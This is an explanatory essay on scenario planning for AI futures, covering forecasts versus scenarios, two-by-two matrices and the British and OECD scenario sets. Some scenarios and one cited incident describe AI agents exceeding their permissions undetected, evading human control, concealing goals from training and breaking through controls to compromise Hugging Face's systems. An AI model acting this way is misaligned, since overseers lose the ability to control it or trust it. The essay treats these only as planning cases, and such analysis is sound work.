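# Scenario planning for AI futures, and reasoning about outcomes nobody has imagined

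## What scenarios are and how they differ from forecasts

Scenario planning is a family of methods for thinking about a future that nobody can predict well. Practitioners write several internally consistent descriptions of how the world might go, then check a plan or belief against all of them. Military planners and governments began working this way in the 1950s, and businesses followed in the 1970s. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual product as a small set of contrasting, plausible futures and stresses that they are not meant as predictions. Researchers and governments now apply the method to artificial intelligence (AI).

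### One question, answered twice

How long a software task will an AI system be able to finish on its own in June 2030? The answer can be given in minutes or hours because METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures each model's "time horizon". METR rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. A stricter version requires 80% success. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, uses METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 137 minutes at 50% success and only 26 minutes at 80%.

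In the data that Hobbs and colleagues had, the horizon was doubling about every seven months. Someone who trusts that trend can start from 26 minutes, allow 58 months (a little over eight doublings), and predict that the best system in June 2030 will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person about 135 hours. This prediction is a forecast, since it commits to a number that anyone can compare with the measurement in June 2030.

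Hobbs and colleagues describe four trajectories, call all of them plausible and assign no probabilities. The table gives their assumption for each trajectory, and the last column uses that assumption to extrapolate from GPT-5's 26 minutes.

| Scenario | What happens to the doubling time | 80% horizon in June 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | About 50 minutes |
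| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | Roughly 7 to 12 hours |
| Progress continues | Stays at seven months | About 135 hours |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | Over a month |

The 135-hour figure appears in both answers, but it is a claim about the world in the forecast and one of four conditions for testing whether a government's plans still make sense in the scenario set. Precise figures matter less in the scenario set, as Hobbs and colleagues say of their own. They call the 10% speed-up fairly arbitrary and note that the fast scenario would come about in 2027 with a 30% speed-up and in 2034 with a 3% one.

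The OECD paper's "progress stalls" scenario illustrates the difference. Its plateau sits at twice GPT-5's level, or about four and a half hours at 50% success. According to the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the 50% horizon had already reached 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. As a forecast, the plateau would have been wrong when it was published. As a scenario it is still useful, because progress could stop at some higher level, and a ministry that had planned only for growth would need to know what to do. But if a missed number does not count against a scenario, it is hard to say what would, and a useless scenario can stay in circulation for a long time.

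### Projections, and four kinds of future

A scenario is an internally consistent description of one way the future could go, which people use to test their thinking or their plans. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, that someone can later score. A projection carries a trend or a model forward under stated assumptions, as in "if the doubling time stays at seven months, the horizon reaches 135 hours." It becomes a forecast when the "if" is dropped, and raw material for a scenario when someone adds an account of why the trend held and what the world looks like as a result. A guide on the website Foresight for Development likewise treats model projections as possible inputs to a scenario or checks on its numbers, not as scenarios themselves.

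Writers in the field do not use "scenario" and "forecast" consistently. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 papers and found no unified terminology. It cites a useful older classification by Börjeson and colleagues, which sorts scenarios by the question they answer: what will happen, what can happen, or how people can reach a given target. Most people would call an answer to the first question a forecast, even if its author calls it a scenario.

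Roger Revelle, an American oceanographer, gave an example of all three questions in the 1960s, in a discussion printed in Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967). Carbon dioxide in the air was rising by about a quarter of a per cent a year, so by 2000 there would be about 25% more of it than in 1900. This projection needed no theory of climate. The effect on temperature depended on causal relations that nobody had settled. On one account the temperature would rise by a few tenths of a degree, and on another by three or four degrees. The remaining question was what climate people wanted, and achieving it might require inventing ways to offset the change.

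Futures researchers often sort futures into four kinds. A *possible* future is anything that could happen, including by mechanisms nobody yet understands. A *plausible* future could happen given how people currently think the world works. A *probable* future is one they expect, and a *preferred* future is one that some people want. Forecasters work with probable futures, and most scenario writers work with plausible ones. Plausibility is a judgement made by particular people at a particular time, and Barnett and colleagues quote the futures scholar Cynthia Selin as saying that scenarios are "always selective and political". Neither forecasts nor scenario sets cover futures that are possible but that no one today finds plausible or has thought of.

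### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Arguments for describing futures without giving odds usually draw on the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight made in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, people can work out the probabilities, either from the structure of the situation, as with dice, or by counting many similar cases. One of Knight's examples was the champagne trade. A producer cannot say which bottles will burst, but knows from experience about what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too unlike any others for counting to help. People still form estimates in these situations, but they have no set of similar cases to check them against.

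Advanced AI looks like a case of that kind, since there are no earlier transitions to machine intelligence from which to calculate a frequency. It may also involve deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model, or the list of possible outcomes. Two researchers who share a model may disagree about whether the next doubling of the horizon will take five months or nine. They may also disagree about the model itself, for example about whether success on tidy software tasks is good evidence of how AI will perform on messy office work. A third researcher may think both have left out the outcome that will matter most.

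The Government Office for Science says that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved with more data or calculation. That seems too strong. Data from METR moved the plausible range a long way within a few months, and the Office rewrote its earlier scenarios because the evidence had changed. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that data will not settle the matter before governments have to act. This is close to what the OECD found when it consulted experts, who reported low confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress to 2030 and could not rule out any of the four trajectories. People still disagree about whether such experts should put rough probabilities on the trajectories anyway. Many statisticians and forecasters hold that a person who has to act always has some odds in mind, and may as well write them down.

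### Kahn's surprise-free world

Herman Kahn, a military strategist at the RAND Corporation in the United States, brought the word "scenario" into planning in the 1950s. At about the same time in France, Gaston Berger was developing a parallel practice that started from the future people wanted. Kahn later moved to social forecasting at the Hudson Institute, where he and Anthony Wiener wrote their essay on the next thirty-three years for the same issue of Daedalus.

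They first listed thirteen long-running trends that seemed likely to continue, including urbanisation, literacy, economic growth and a growing capacity for mass destruction. They then looked back over the century in blocks of thirty-three years to see how events had clustered. Finally, they extrapolated key quantities to build a "surprise-free" projection, by which they meant one that seems "less surprising than any other specific possibility". A naive extrapolation gave a world population of 7.2 billion in 2000. The surprise-free projection, which also took account of other changes demographers then expected, gave 6.4 billion. The actual number was about 6.1 billion.

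Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free projection excluded major upheavals in the established nations from war, revolution, famine, depression or new mass movements, the kind of events that had dominated the century so far. They doubted that anyone speculating in 1900 or 1933 would have foreseen most of what followed, and they wrote that a thirty-three-year period without many surprises would itself be very surprising. The surprise-free world can be more likely than any other single world described in similar detail and still be very unlikely, because there are so many alternatives.

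To remedy this, they surrounded the "Standard World" with eight variations, some more integrated, some more inward-looking, and some in greater disarray. In all eight, they assumed that the older states would see few and minor border changes, so having several scenarios gave no protection if that assumption was wrong. Two variations featured an eroded Communist movement, which looks prescient, but their table for the year 2000 still includes East Germany and a Soviet Union of 350 million people. Neither country existed by the end of 1991.

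### Wack at Shell

The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought scenario planning into the corporate world in the 1970s. Pierre Wack, who led the work in Shell's London planning office, wrote the best-known account of it in two 1985 articles for the *Harvard Business Review*. His team's early scenarios put numbers on uncertainties that everyone already recognised, and managers found little in them to act on. So the team began to separate what was truly uncertain from what earlier events had settled. Wack compared the settled outcomes to a flood on the Ganges, which anyone who has seen heavy rain on the upper river can predict will reach the towns downstream within days.

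The causes of a rise in oil prices were already in place. Demand was climbing, and some of the largest exporters had little use for more revenue, so they had good reason to leave oil in the ground. By 1972 the team was telling managers that the steady growth in their plans would require several miracles at once, and that they should prepare for a sharp price increase.

The rise in oil prices came in the autumn of 1973, with an Arab-Israeli war and an embargo. Wack's team had given managers an explanation for such a rise in advance, without predicting the war or the date. Managers who had absorbed the explanation could recognise the change as lasting and had less reason to wait for prices to fall back. This worked only in part. By Wack's account, the scenarios had interested people across the company well before they changed what much of it did.

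It is hard to say how much the scenarios helped Shell. The main account comes from the man who built them, writing twelve years later about a success, and no one can observe how Shell would have fared in 1973 without them. The story is good evidence that reasoning about causes can reveal a break in a trend before it happens, but weaker evidence that companies with scenarios do better than companies without them.

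### Why AI invites the method

Much of the argument about AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do nearly any cognitive task at least as well as people can. This definition is loose enough that it could include both a system that matches most people at most cognitive tasks and one that beats experts at virtually all of them, and the two could arrive years apart. People who name different dates for AGI may therefore expect the same rate of progress.

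The time horizon doesn't measure AGI either. In a 2025 comparison that Hobbs and colleagues reproduce, leading systems managed software tasks of 137 minutes at 50% success, but less than two minutes of operating an ordinary computer by sight. The self-driving horizon was doubling every 20 months, far more slowly than the software horizon.

Experts also interpret the same evidence differently. When GPT-5 appeared, users of a public rating site did not prefer it to the older GPT-4o, and some people considered it a disappointment. Yet it scored 99.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. Several of the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted thought that most users never pose the kind of problem that would reveal the improvement. The later rise in METR's figures suggests that progress had not stalled in 2025, but it does not show how long the progress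 will last.

Whether the result will be good is a separate question from how fast AI will advance. One person may expect AGI within a few years and welcome it, while another expects slow progress with a great deal of damage along the way, a combination that also appears in the UK government's scenarios. "Optimist" and "pessimist" therefore describe only how well someone expects things to turn out, not how fast. People who disagree on either point can still work with the same scenario, because they don't have to believe it will happen to ask what they would do if it did.

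Scenario papers have become more common in the computing literature. Barnett and colleagues counted about two a year from 2015 to 2020, and 15 in 2024. Their sample included 21 papers that dealt mainly with AI, and 20 of those came out in 2022 or later.

### Five ways of working

Some teams build contrasting scenarios by combining different outcomes of a few critical uncertainties, which are important factors whose course nobody knows. Others write a single storyline in dated steps, as Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues did in *AI 2027* (2025), so that readers can check each step. Forecasters attach probabilities to scenarios, which lets people score them and bet on them. Analysts of deep uncertainty start with a plan, test it against a very large number of futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. More philosophical work deals with outcomes that nobody has listed, for instance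 by reserving some probability for "something else".

The last of these directly addresses a problem that the other four also have, which is what to do about futures missing from the list. Kahn and Wiener, for example, wrote down eight variations on the year 2000, and the Soviet Union survived in all of them.

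## The two-by-two scenario matrix

The best-known way to build a set of scenarios is to cross two critical uncertainties. Each uncertainty has two extremes, so crossing them gives a grid with four cells, and the team writes one scenario per cell. Global Business Network (GBN), a consultancy that former Shell planners helped found, developed this scenario matrix in the 1980s for managers with little time and for strategy departments with shrinking budgets.

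### Why four

In *Plotting Your Scenarios* (1998), Peter Schwartz and Jay Ogilvy, two of GBN's founders, ask for scenarios that are "absorbing, convincing stories". Four such stories are few enough for a manager to remember and retell in a meeting. The title of a 1996 book by Kees van der Heijden, another former Shell planner, summarizes the aim well: *Scenarios: The Art of Strategic Conversation*. According to *Scenario Planning (2x2)*, an online guide from Product on Purpose, four worlds offer enough variety to break the habit of planning for a single future "without overwhelming a group".

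The matrix also lets people take part without giving up their own view of the odds. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues write in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight* that a good scenario in the Oxford school of scenario planning is "plausible, not probable". Someone who expects AI to stall only has to agree that the boom a colleague expects could happen. Ramirez and colleagues go further and call probability judgements impossible under deep uncertainty, which many forecasters dispute.

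### From a question to four worlds

Building the matrix begins with a focal question, ideally one that somebody has to decide. Suppose a government wants AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to take over routine cases in its benefits office, and is considering disbanding the human teams by 2028. The focal question is how far it should go.

Next, the team lists driving forces, the things that could change the answer. These might include the pace of AI progress, whether AI systems act as intended, the price of electricity, the ageing of the population and the number of companies that own the best models.

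The team then ranks the list. In the Center for Scenario Planning's *Impact/Uncertainty Grid*, people score every factor from one to ten for potential impact and again for uncertainty. Factors with little impact become secondary elements. A factor with high impact and low uncertainty is a trend, like the flood in Wack's Ganges example, and belongs in all four scenarios. Population ageing is one such trend, since most of the pensioners of 2030 are already in their sixties. Only factors that score high on both counts are critical uncertainties. The scores reflect the participants' beliefs, so a different group may end up with different axes.

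Suppose this group chooses the pace of capability gains as one axis and control as the other. FoAM's workshop guide, *2x2 Uncertainty*, tells users to treat each axis as a continuum and name its two ends. Specific ends help because people who agree on "fast" may have very different worlds in mind. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives figures the group could use for pace. In its "modest" scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In its "extreme" scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers has no job. For control, one end might be that AI acts as intended, meaning agents stay within their permissions and most failures are ordinary mistakes. The other end might be that agents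 regularly take actions nobody authorised.

FoAM suggests turning a cell into a story by asking how the wider world got there from the present, how the local situation changed and who the protagonists are. The table gives each story in two sentences, with a signpost that would suggest the world was heading that way.

| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Signpost |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable tools (slow, as intended) | Agents settle standard claims and pass anything odd to a caseworker. The economy grows slightly faster than it otherwise would, and the benefits office is smaller but recognisable. | Insurers sell cheap cover for errors by AI agents, while office employment barely moves through 2028. |
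| Unreliable tools (slow, often not as intended) | Agents are little better than those of 2027, and they still close cases and alter records without permission. The office hires people to check them, and most of the promised savings disappear. | Two new generations of models bring little gain in ability and no fall in unauthorised actions. |
| Controlled boom (fast, as intended) | AI does almost half of the office work that people did in 2026, and does it within its permissions. Output soars, but so many office workers have lost their jobs that the benefits office faces a flood of claims. | Economic growth doubles within two years, while outside auditors find that unauthorised actions are rare. |
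| Uncontrolled boom (fast, often not as intended) | AI does just as much work, but agents often exceed their permissions and staff find out late or never. Governments hesitate to switch the systems off because few people still know how to do the job. | After a serious unauthorised action, large employers keep the same agents running because they cannot manage without them. |

The team now tests its plan in each scenario. If the government disbands the human teams by 2028, then in Reliable tools it will have too few caseworkers for unusual claims, and in Unreliable tools it will have to rehire. In Controlled boom the plan works if someone has budgeted for the claims. In Uncontrolled boom the government can't reverse the plan. Keeping a core of trained staff who can run the office without AI for a few weeks would help in every scenario except Controlled boom, where it would cost a little.

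The last step is to watch for signposts. O'Reilly's *Scenario Planning for AI and the Jobless Future*, an article from the American technology publisher, calls them "news from the future" and sorts real headlines by the quadrant they support. Snyder (2026), in *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030*, written for business leaders at the Wharton School, introduces his four trajectories with six months of signals "often pointing in very different directions". The first signal is an incident in which AI agents broke through their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the grid's control axis, this counts towards the two scenarios in which AI often does not act as intended, but one incident can't settle the matter because the axis measures how often such things happen.

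### Placing an optimist and a pessimist

An optimist would expect Controlled boom if she thinks progress will be fast, and Reliable tools if she thinks it will be slow. A pessimist who fears loss of control would expect Uncontrolled boom, or Unreliable tools if she doubts that progress will last. But a pessimist could also expect Controlled boom, because AI that does exactly what its owners intend could still put a fifth of office workers out of a job.

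Real people are harder to place in the matrix. Financial Express' *AI and 2030* reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, sees effectively no chance of AI ending the world by 2030. His view rules out only the most extreme version of Uncontrolled boom. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Someone whose estimate is slightly above 10% could think another cell more likely and still want to prepare mostly for Uncontrolled boom, because its losses would be so much greater. A workshop that asks people to "pick their cell" will therefore get muddled answers unless it asks separately which future they expect and which they would prepare for first.

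### Matrices in use

The OECD built a two-by-two matrix for its Global Strategy Group's October 2024 meeting on the future of global AI governance (OECD, 2024). The axes were how far the global governance system would prioritise "safety and responsibility" and how far it would prioritise "inclusion and access". In the ideal scenario the system achieves both, and trustworthy AI benefits everyone. In two "suboptimal" scenarios it pursues one at the expense of the other, and in the worst case it achieves neither. The OECD sensibly asked participants to discuss the same two themes in every scenario, which made the four discussions easier to compare. One theme covered development, work and social cohesion, and the other covered competition and shifts in global power.

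Companies use the matrix on narrower questions. Unum, a British insurer that sells employee benefits, began a scenario exercise in January 2025 and finished its scenarios by mid-March. According to Ramirez and colleagues, the team started from the company's "ghost scenario", the future its executives already took for granted, which was roughly a continuation of current trends with moderate disruption from AI. The team gave workshop groups cards with opposing claims, for example that AI creates high-skilled jobs or that it displaces workers widely, and asked them to map a plausible chain of events to 2040. The resulting scenarios differed in whether AI mainly displaces or creates jobs, and in how much the government intervenes in the labour market. Unum kept the ghost scenario as one of its four so that executives could see their own assumptions as one possible future among several.

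Ramirez and colleagues report that the exercise clarified the strategic decisions under review. However, two of the four are managers at the companies they describe, and the other two direct scenario programmes at Oxford. Their account is reasonable evidence that a company can complete such an exercise in ten weeks, but it gives little reason to think Unum made better choices as a result.

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is also about work, and crosses the pace of AI progress with the readiness of the workforce. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a 2026 project by the foreign policy researchers Brandt and Segal for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, uses different axes. It crosses the concentration of advanced AI with the coherence of the rules that govern it. Two governments that each read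 a different one of these would come away with rather different ideas of what is uncertain about AI.

### One axis instead of two

An earlier article from O'Reilly uses a single axis. At one end, AI is an "economic singularity", with systems that can do most of today's cognitive work and transform the economy within the decade. At the other, it is a "normal technology", a view the article credits to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. On that view, even true AGI would take decades to spread, because companies would still face integration costs, regulation and resistance from staff.

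The matrix helps readers judge which scenario a piece of news makes more likely. A breakthrough in robotics would point towards the singularity. Continued reliance on human oversight that cancels out AI's productivity gains would point towards normal technology. O'Reilly watches most closely to see whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google first finds a business in which customers pay more for AI than it costs to supply.

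But the axis combines how good AI gets, how fast companies adopt it and whether one company takes most of the market, and these need not move together. The article itself covers possibilities that don't fit neatly on the axis. It lists signs of an investment bubble separately, since a bubble could burst under either scenario, and adds ten "what if" questions about possibilities such as energy shortages, a major security incident and a political backlash. It also acknowledges that the most likely outcome is somewhere in between, such as something like AGI for coding and text but ordinary progress in physical tasks.

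The later article on jobs moves to two axes. The first combines capability and adoption into the "scale and size of impact", and the second is whether companies use AI to do the same work more cheaply or to do more. The most interesting of the four scenarios is the "Slow Squeeze", in which companies use AI to cut costs and the impact is slow. It looks like a normal economy with a few fewer entry-level jobs every year, so people debating whether AI will lead to a singularity or be a normal technology would easily miss it.

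### Nearly empty cells

A matrix works best when its axes are independent. Suppose a group thinks slow and fast progress are equally likely, and that AI is as likely to be controlled as not. If speed and control don't affect each other, each cell has a 25% chance. Now suppose fast progress leaves developers less time for testing, so AI acts as intended in 80% of slow worlds but only 20% of fast ones. The chance of control is still 50% overall, but Reliable tools and Uncontrolled boom now have a 40% chance each, and the other two cells have 10% each. With a stronger link, the group would find those two scenarios hard to believe, and the matrix would effectively have one axis.

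When the two axes are not independent, practitioners either choose new axes, as Product on Purpose advises, or combine the linked factors. O'Reilly considered AI capability and adoption as separate axes, then combined them. But in both of O'Reilly's low-impact cells, AI capability keeps growing and only adoption is gradual, so the combined grid leaves out a world in which AI stops improving.

Even independent axes can leave cells nearly empty, as in the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) project. Brandt and Segal received 362 responses from people who used sliders to say what they expected by 2035. On who would be able to build the most advanced AI, 46% expected a few actors and 54% expected dozens, with only 10% near the middle, which is the kind of split a critical uncertainty should produce. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* suggests that the two camps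 disagree about whether progress will keep requiring ever larger and costlier models. On governance, by contrast, more than 80% expected fragmentation. If answers on the two axes were independent, each of the two cells with coherent governance would hold about a tenth of the respondents or fewer.

By the ranking rule, a factor on which 80% agree looks more like a trend than a critical uncertainty. One reason to keep it is that over 70% of respondents in the same survey thought a serious AI accident or a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, so a single event could fill the thin cells. Which cells are thin also depends a good deal on who answers. The sample was 84% North American, and on the other axis, 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and older. A team that has only four scenarios can reasonably keep an unlikely one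 only if it can name the event that would bring it about.

### The good corner

The OECD labelled one corner ideal and the opposite corner worst. If a grid has a good corner, people tend to argue for it when they should be asking what they would do in the other three. O'Reilly's article on jobs does this openly. It defines a robust strategy as one that makes sense in any future, then advises business leaders to "aim for the upper right quadrant", where companies adopt AI fast and use it to do more. It argues that this will pay off even if everyone else chooses otherwise, but never considers what would happen in the Slow Squeeze to a company that expands while its customers' wages stagnate.

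Some practitioners would answer that scenarios are meant to influence which future happens. *Four futures for AI* (instrumentation.co.za, 2026) cites Clem Sunter, who presented South Africans under apartheid with a "high road" of negotiation and a "low road" of conflict. Later scenario exercises such as Mont Fleur also tried to influence the country's choice. Governments have some say over global AI governance, so the OECD's ideal corner can serve as a goal. This answer is weaker when the group has little influence over the axis, as with a benefits office, which cannot choose Controlled boom.

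A better remedy is to write some harm into every cell and some benefit into most. The World Economic Forum's four scenarios come close. According to *ИИ заступает на смену*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, even the scenario with rapid progress and a well-prepared workforce has continuing job losses, rules that lag behind the technology and growing inequality. Only the scenario with gradual progress and a prepared workforce keeps displacement limited. Neither end of CFR's capability axis is obviously good, since having a handful of AI powers would bring dangers and so would having dozens.

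### Everything that is not an axis

Two axes are very few for a subject like AI. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) describes a survey of 131 possible benefits, risks and solutions that the organisation drew up with its experts. The results were meant to feed into scenarios. According to the OECD (2025), the group's scenarios then became a key input to the strategy meeting, whose matrix had only two dimensions.

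Factors left off the axes can go into the stories, but each story can give a factor only one value. Whoever writes Controlled boom has to decide whether three companies or three hundred own the best models, and the reader never sees the other version. Making a factor an axis also doesn't guarantee that the stories will contain what matters. *Traditional business planning doesn't cut it anymore*, an article in Fast Company, describes an unnamed firm that used economic stability and technological innovation as its two axes in 2019 and was then overtaken by generative AI. The article doesn't give enough detail to check the anecdote, but it fits a weakness that practitioners admit. FoAM, which uses the method, finds the resulting scenarios "not too surprising" and closer to caricatures of the present than to radically imaginative futures. It still values the ranking step, because working out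 what is both important and uncertain can clarify a problem even if nobody writes a scenario.

O'Reilly advises repeating the exercise with other pairs of axes, and also keeps a list of news that fits none of the quadrants. One entry is an American labour market in which workers cling to their jobs and companies neither hire nor fire. Such a list takes little effort to keep and can reveal that an axis is missing. Repeating the exercise soon produces too many scenarios, however. Six critical uncertainties make 15 possible pairs and 60 cells, far more than anyone will remember, and each cell still combines only two factors. FoAM allows a third axis, which turns the grid into a cube with eight scenarios. Teams that want to vary more factors at once have to give up the grid, as the Government Office for Science did when it wanted a shared baseline for planning across the British government.

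## Scenario sets built from many uncertainties

One alternative to the grid is morphological analysis. The team lists several factors, defines the states each could take, forms every combination of those states and removes the combinations that contradict themselves. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the method in the mid-twentieth century, and Tom Ritchey later adapted it to policy questions that are hard to quantify.

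### Thirty-two worlds and forty checks

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), developed in 2023 with advice from more than 70 experts, illustrates the steps. The team began with 27 uncertainties, including the supply of computing power and the level of global conflict. It grouped them into five factors: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. It then gave each factor two extreme but plausible states for 2030. Capability, for instance, would either improve gradually in systems that respond to requests under human oversight, or reach an early form of AGI that can set its own goals.

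Five factors with two states each make 32 combinations. It is hard to judge a whole world at once, so analysts take two states at a time, each from a different factor, and judge whether both could be true together. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has four pairings of states, which gives 40 cells to judge. A single "no" removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three factors can still vary in eight ways. The method saves more work as the problem grows. Six factors with five states each make 15,625 combinations but only 375 cells.

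Some teams grade the consistency of each pair instead of giving a yes or no. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), which imagined future civilisations to work out what traces of technology might be detectable from afar, scored each pair from 0 for no consistency to 3 for high consistency. The researchers used arguments from the language model Claude but made the decisions themselves. Grading helps because many pairs are awkward but not impossible, and a team may want to keep a world that a yes-or-no judgement would have excluded.

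The British team's checks cut the 32 combinations to 13. Excluding four well-chosen pairs is enough to do that, so a few judgements about what can't go together may remove more than half of the combinations. The methodology chapter gives the totals but doesn't list the excluded pairs, which makes those judgements hard to challenge.

Experts then voted on the 13, and the Government Office for Science used the votes to choose five that it considered diverse and interesting enough. Unlike a consistency check, which is meant to remove impossible worlds, this vote removed possible ones. The Office also deliberately left out largely benign futures. It wanted to test government policies against the scenarios, so it wrote them without any new British policy, and most of its experts thought a good outcome would need some. That is sensible for a stress test, but anyone who took the five as the full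 range of possible futures would be too pessimistic.

Finally, the writers restored some of the detail that the two-state factors had removed. The "higher use" state had combined wide use of AI with positive public feeling, and the "lower use" state had combined limited use with negative feeling. The scenario "AI Disrupts the Workforce" fits neither state, because companies deploy AI across the economy and face a strong public backlash.

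### The British set of 2026

For the June 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science kept the method and rewrote the scenarios. It made job losses a separate factor, since how widely companies use AI and what happens to jobs are different questions. There are now six factors, which the Office scores from 1 to 5:

- Capability runs from slowing progress to AI that outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities.
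- Distribution and model access runs from a few companies and countries controlling the best AI to many competing, with affordable access for all.
- Security runs from AI that often evades human control, alongside severe misuse, to AI that acts as intended, with misuse rarer and milder.
- Adoption runs from uneven use with tight limits on autonomy to AI embedded throughout the economy and daily life.
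- Labour displacement runs from AI that mainly helps workers to AI that mainly replaces them.
- Global cooperation runs from rivalry and conflict to shared standards, with some competition remaining.

The five scenarios score as follows.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
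| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and AI causes less disruption than people expected. Progress is just as slow in Open Frontier, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best closed ones, so attackers have them too. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, yet people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear. AI is equally capable in Transformation Economy, but two American companies dominate the market and only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything and conceals goals it picked up during training. The Office gives no likelihoods for any of the five.

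The Office added a new scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. The set is more varied than five scenarios might suggest, because no two share a score on more than one factor. Even so, the scenarios contain only 75 of the 375 possible pairs of scores. Most of the missing pairs hardly matter, since few plans depend on whether adoption is a 4 or a 5, but a few matter a great deal.

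Capability reaches 5 only where security is 1, so the set has no very fast version of the Controlled boom in the previous section's grid. The closest match is Augmented Growth, with a capability of 3. The Office's reason for the pairing is that in Take-Off an arms race leads developers to neglect safety. But a reader could easily conclude that very fast progress means losing control of AI, which the Office does not claim. AI that surpassed experts and obeyed its owners would also raise the separate problem of who gets to give the orders. Take-Off touches on this problem by having an American public-private partnership control the best systems. Most readers will still worry first about the AI that is deceiving everyone, and tools for detecting deception would do little to stop the wrong people from using an obedient AI.

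The other large gap is high capability with low adoption. In every scenario where capability is 3 or more, adoption is at least 4. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume this link and that it might not hold. Restricted access, law, organisational habits or culture could hold adoption back, and fewer people might then lose their jobs. A finance ministry whose revenue forecasts depend on AI raising productivity needs to consider a world in which AI could do most office work but companies barely use it, and none of the five scenarios covers this.

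Users can narrow the set further. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios to its own work and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that advanced AI will exist anyway, so the strategic question for health care is how the country deploys and governs it. This saved effort, but it removed both scenarios in which AI progress slows. A health service that counts on AI to relieve staff shortages should probably test its plans against those scenarios too.

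### Capability on its own

Hobbs and colleagues built their four OECD trajectories around a single question, how capable AI will be by 2030. They score each trajectory from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including language, creativity, memory and physical manipulation, where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine.

Nine such scales allow nearly two million profiles. Hobbs and colleagues narrow these to four trajectories by assuming that the different abilities keep improving at about their current relative rates. They then add eight variants, two for each trajectory, most of which break that assumption. In "Forgetful AI", overall progress continues, but weak memory holds back social skills and problem solving. In "Digital-Only AI", vision and robotics lag behind. In "Simple AI Agents", a version of the stall, developers still make AI better at checking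 its own work, so it can handle simple computer tasks alone. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that these twelve futures do not cover everything plausible. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The OECD trajectories vary only capability and leave the other factors open. Hobbs and colleagues note that rapid technical progress could coincide with slow public adoption, the combination missing from the British set, and that stalled progress could coincide with high investment. But a ministry has to work out the effects on jobs, crime and international relations for itself. One practical solution is to cross the OECD trajectories with whichever factor matters most to the ministry's plans.

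The two sets also assume different minimum levels of AI capability. A capability score of 1 in the British set still means AI substantially better than what was available in mid-2026. In both of its slow scenarios, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. In the OECD's lowest trajectory, progress stops soon after 2025, and AI still needs detailed prompting and frequent review. Slow Burn is therefore closer to the OECD's "progress slows" than to its "progress stalls".

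This leaves a gap between the two sets. AI had already passed the OECD's plateau on software tasks by February 2026, so a halt at the mid-2026 level would lie above the OECD's floor and below the British one. Hobbs and colleagues offer a way to fill the gap by noting that their trajectories could unfold on other timescales, such as rapid progress through 2027 followed by a plateau. The Office points out that even if progress slows, developers can gain capability by integrating existing systems in new ways. That is a good reason to expect some improvement, but it does less to justify leaving out a much lower floor.

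### From 25 parameters to five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, developed the scenario set *Advanced AI Possible Futures* for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team listed 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI, then kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another. It set aside earlier causes, such as a public backlash, and later consequences, such as job losses, which the British team had made a separate factor. Both choices are defensible, since the Centre was mainly interested in how governments should manage the development of advanced AI, while the Office was writing for every department.

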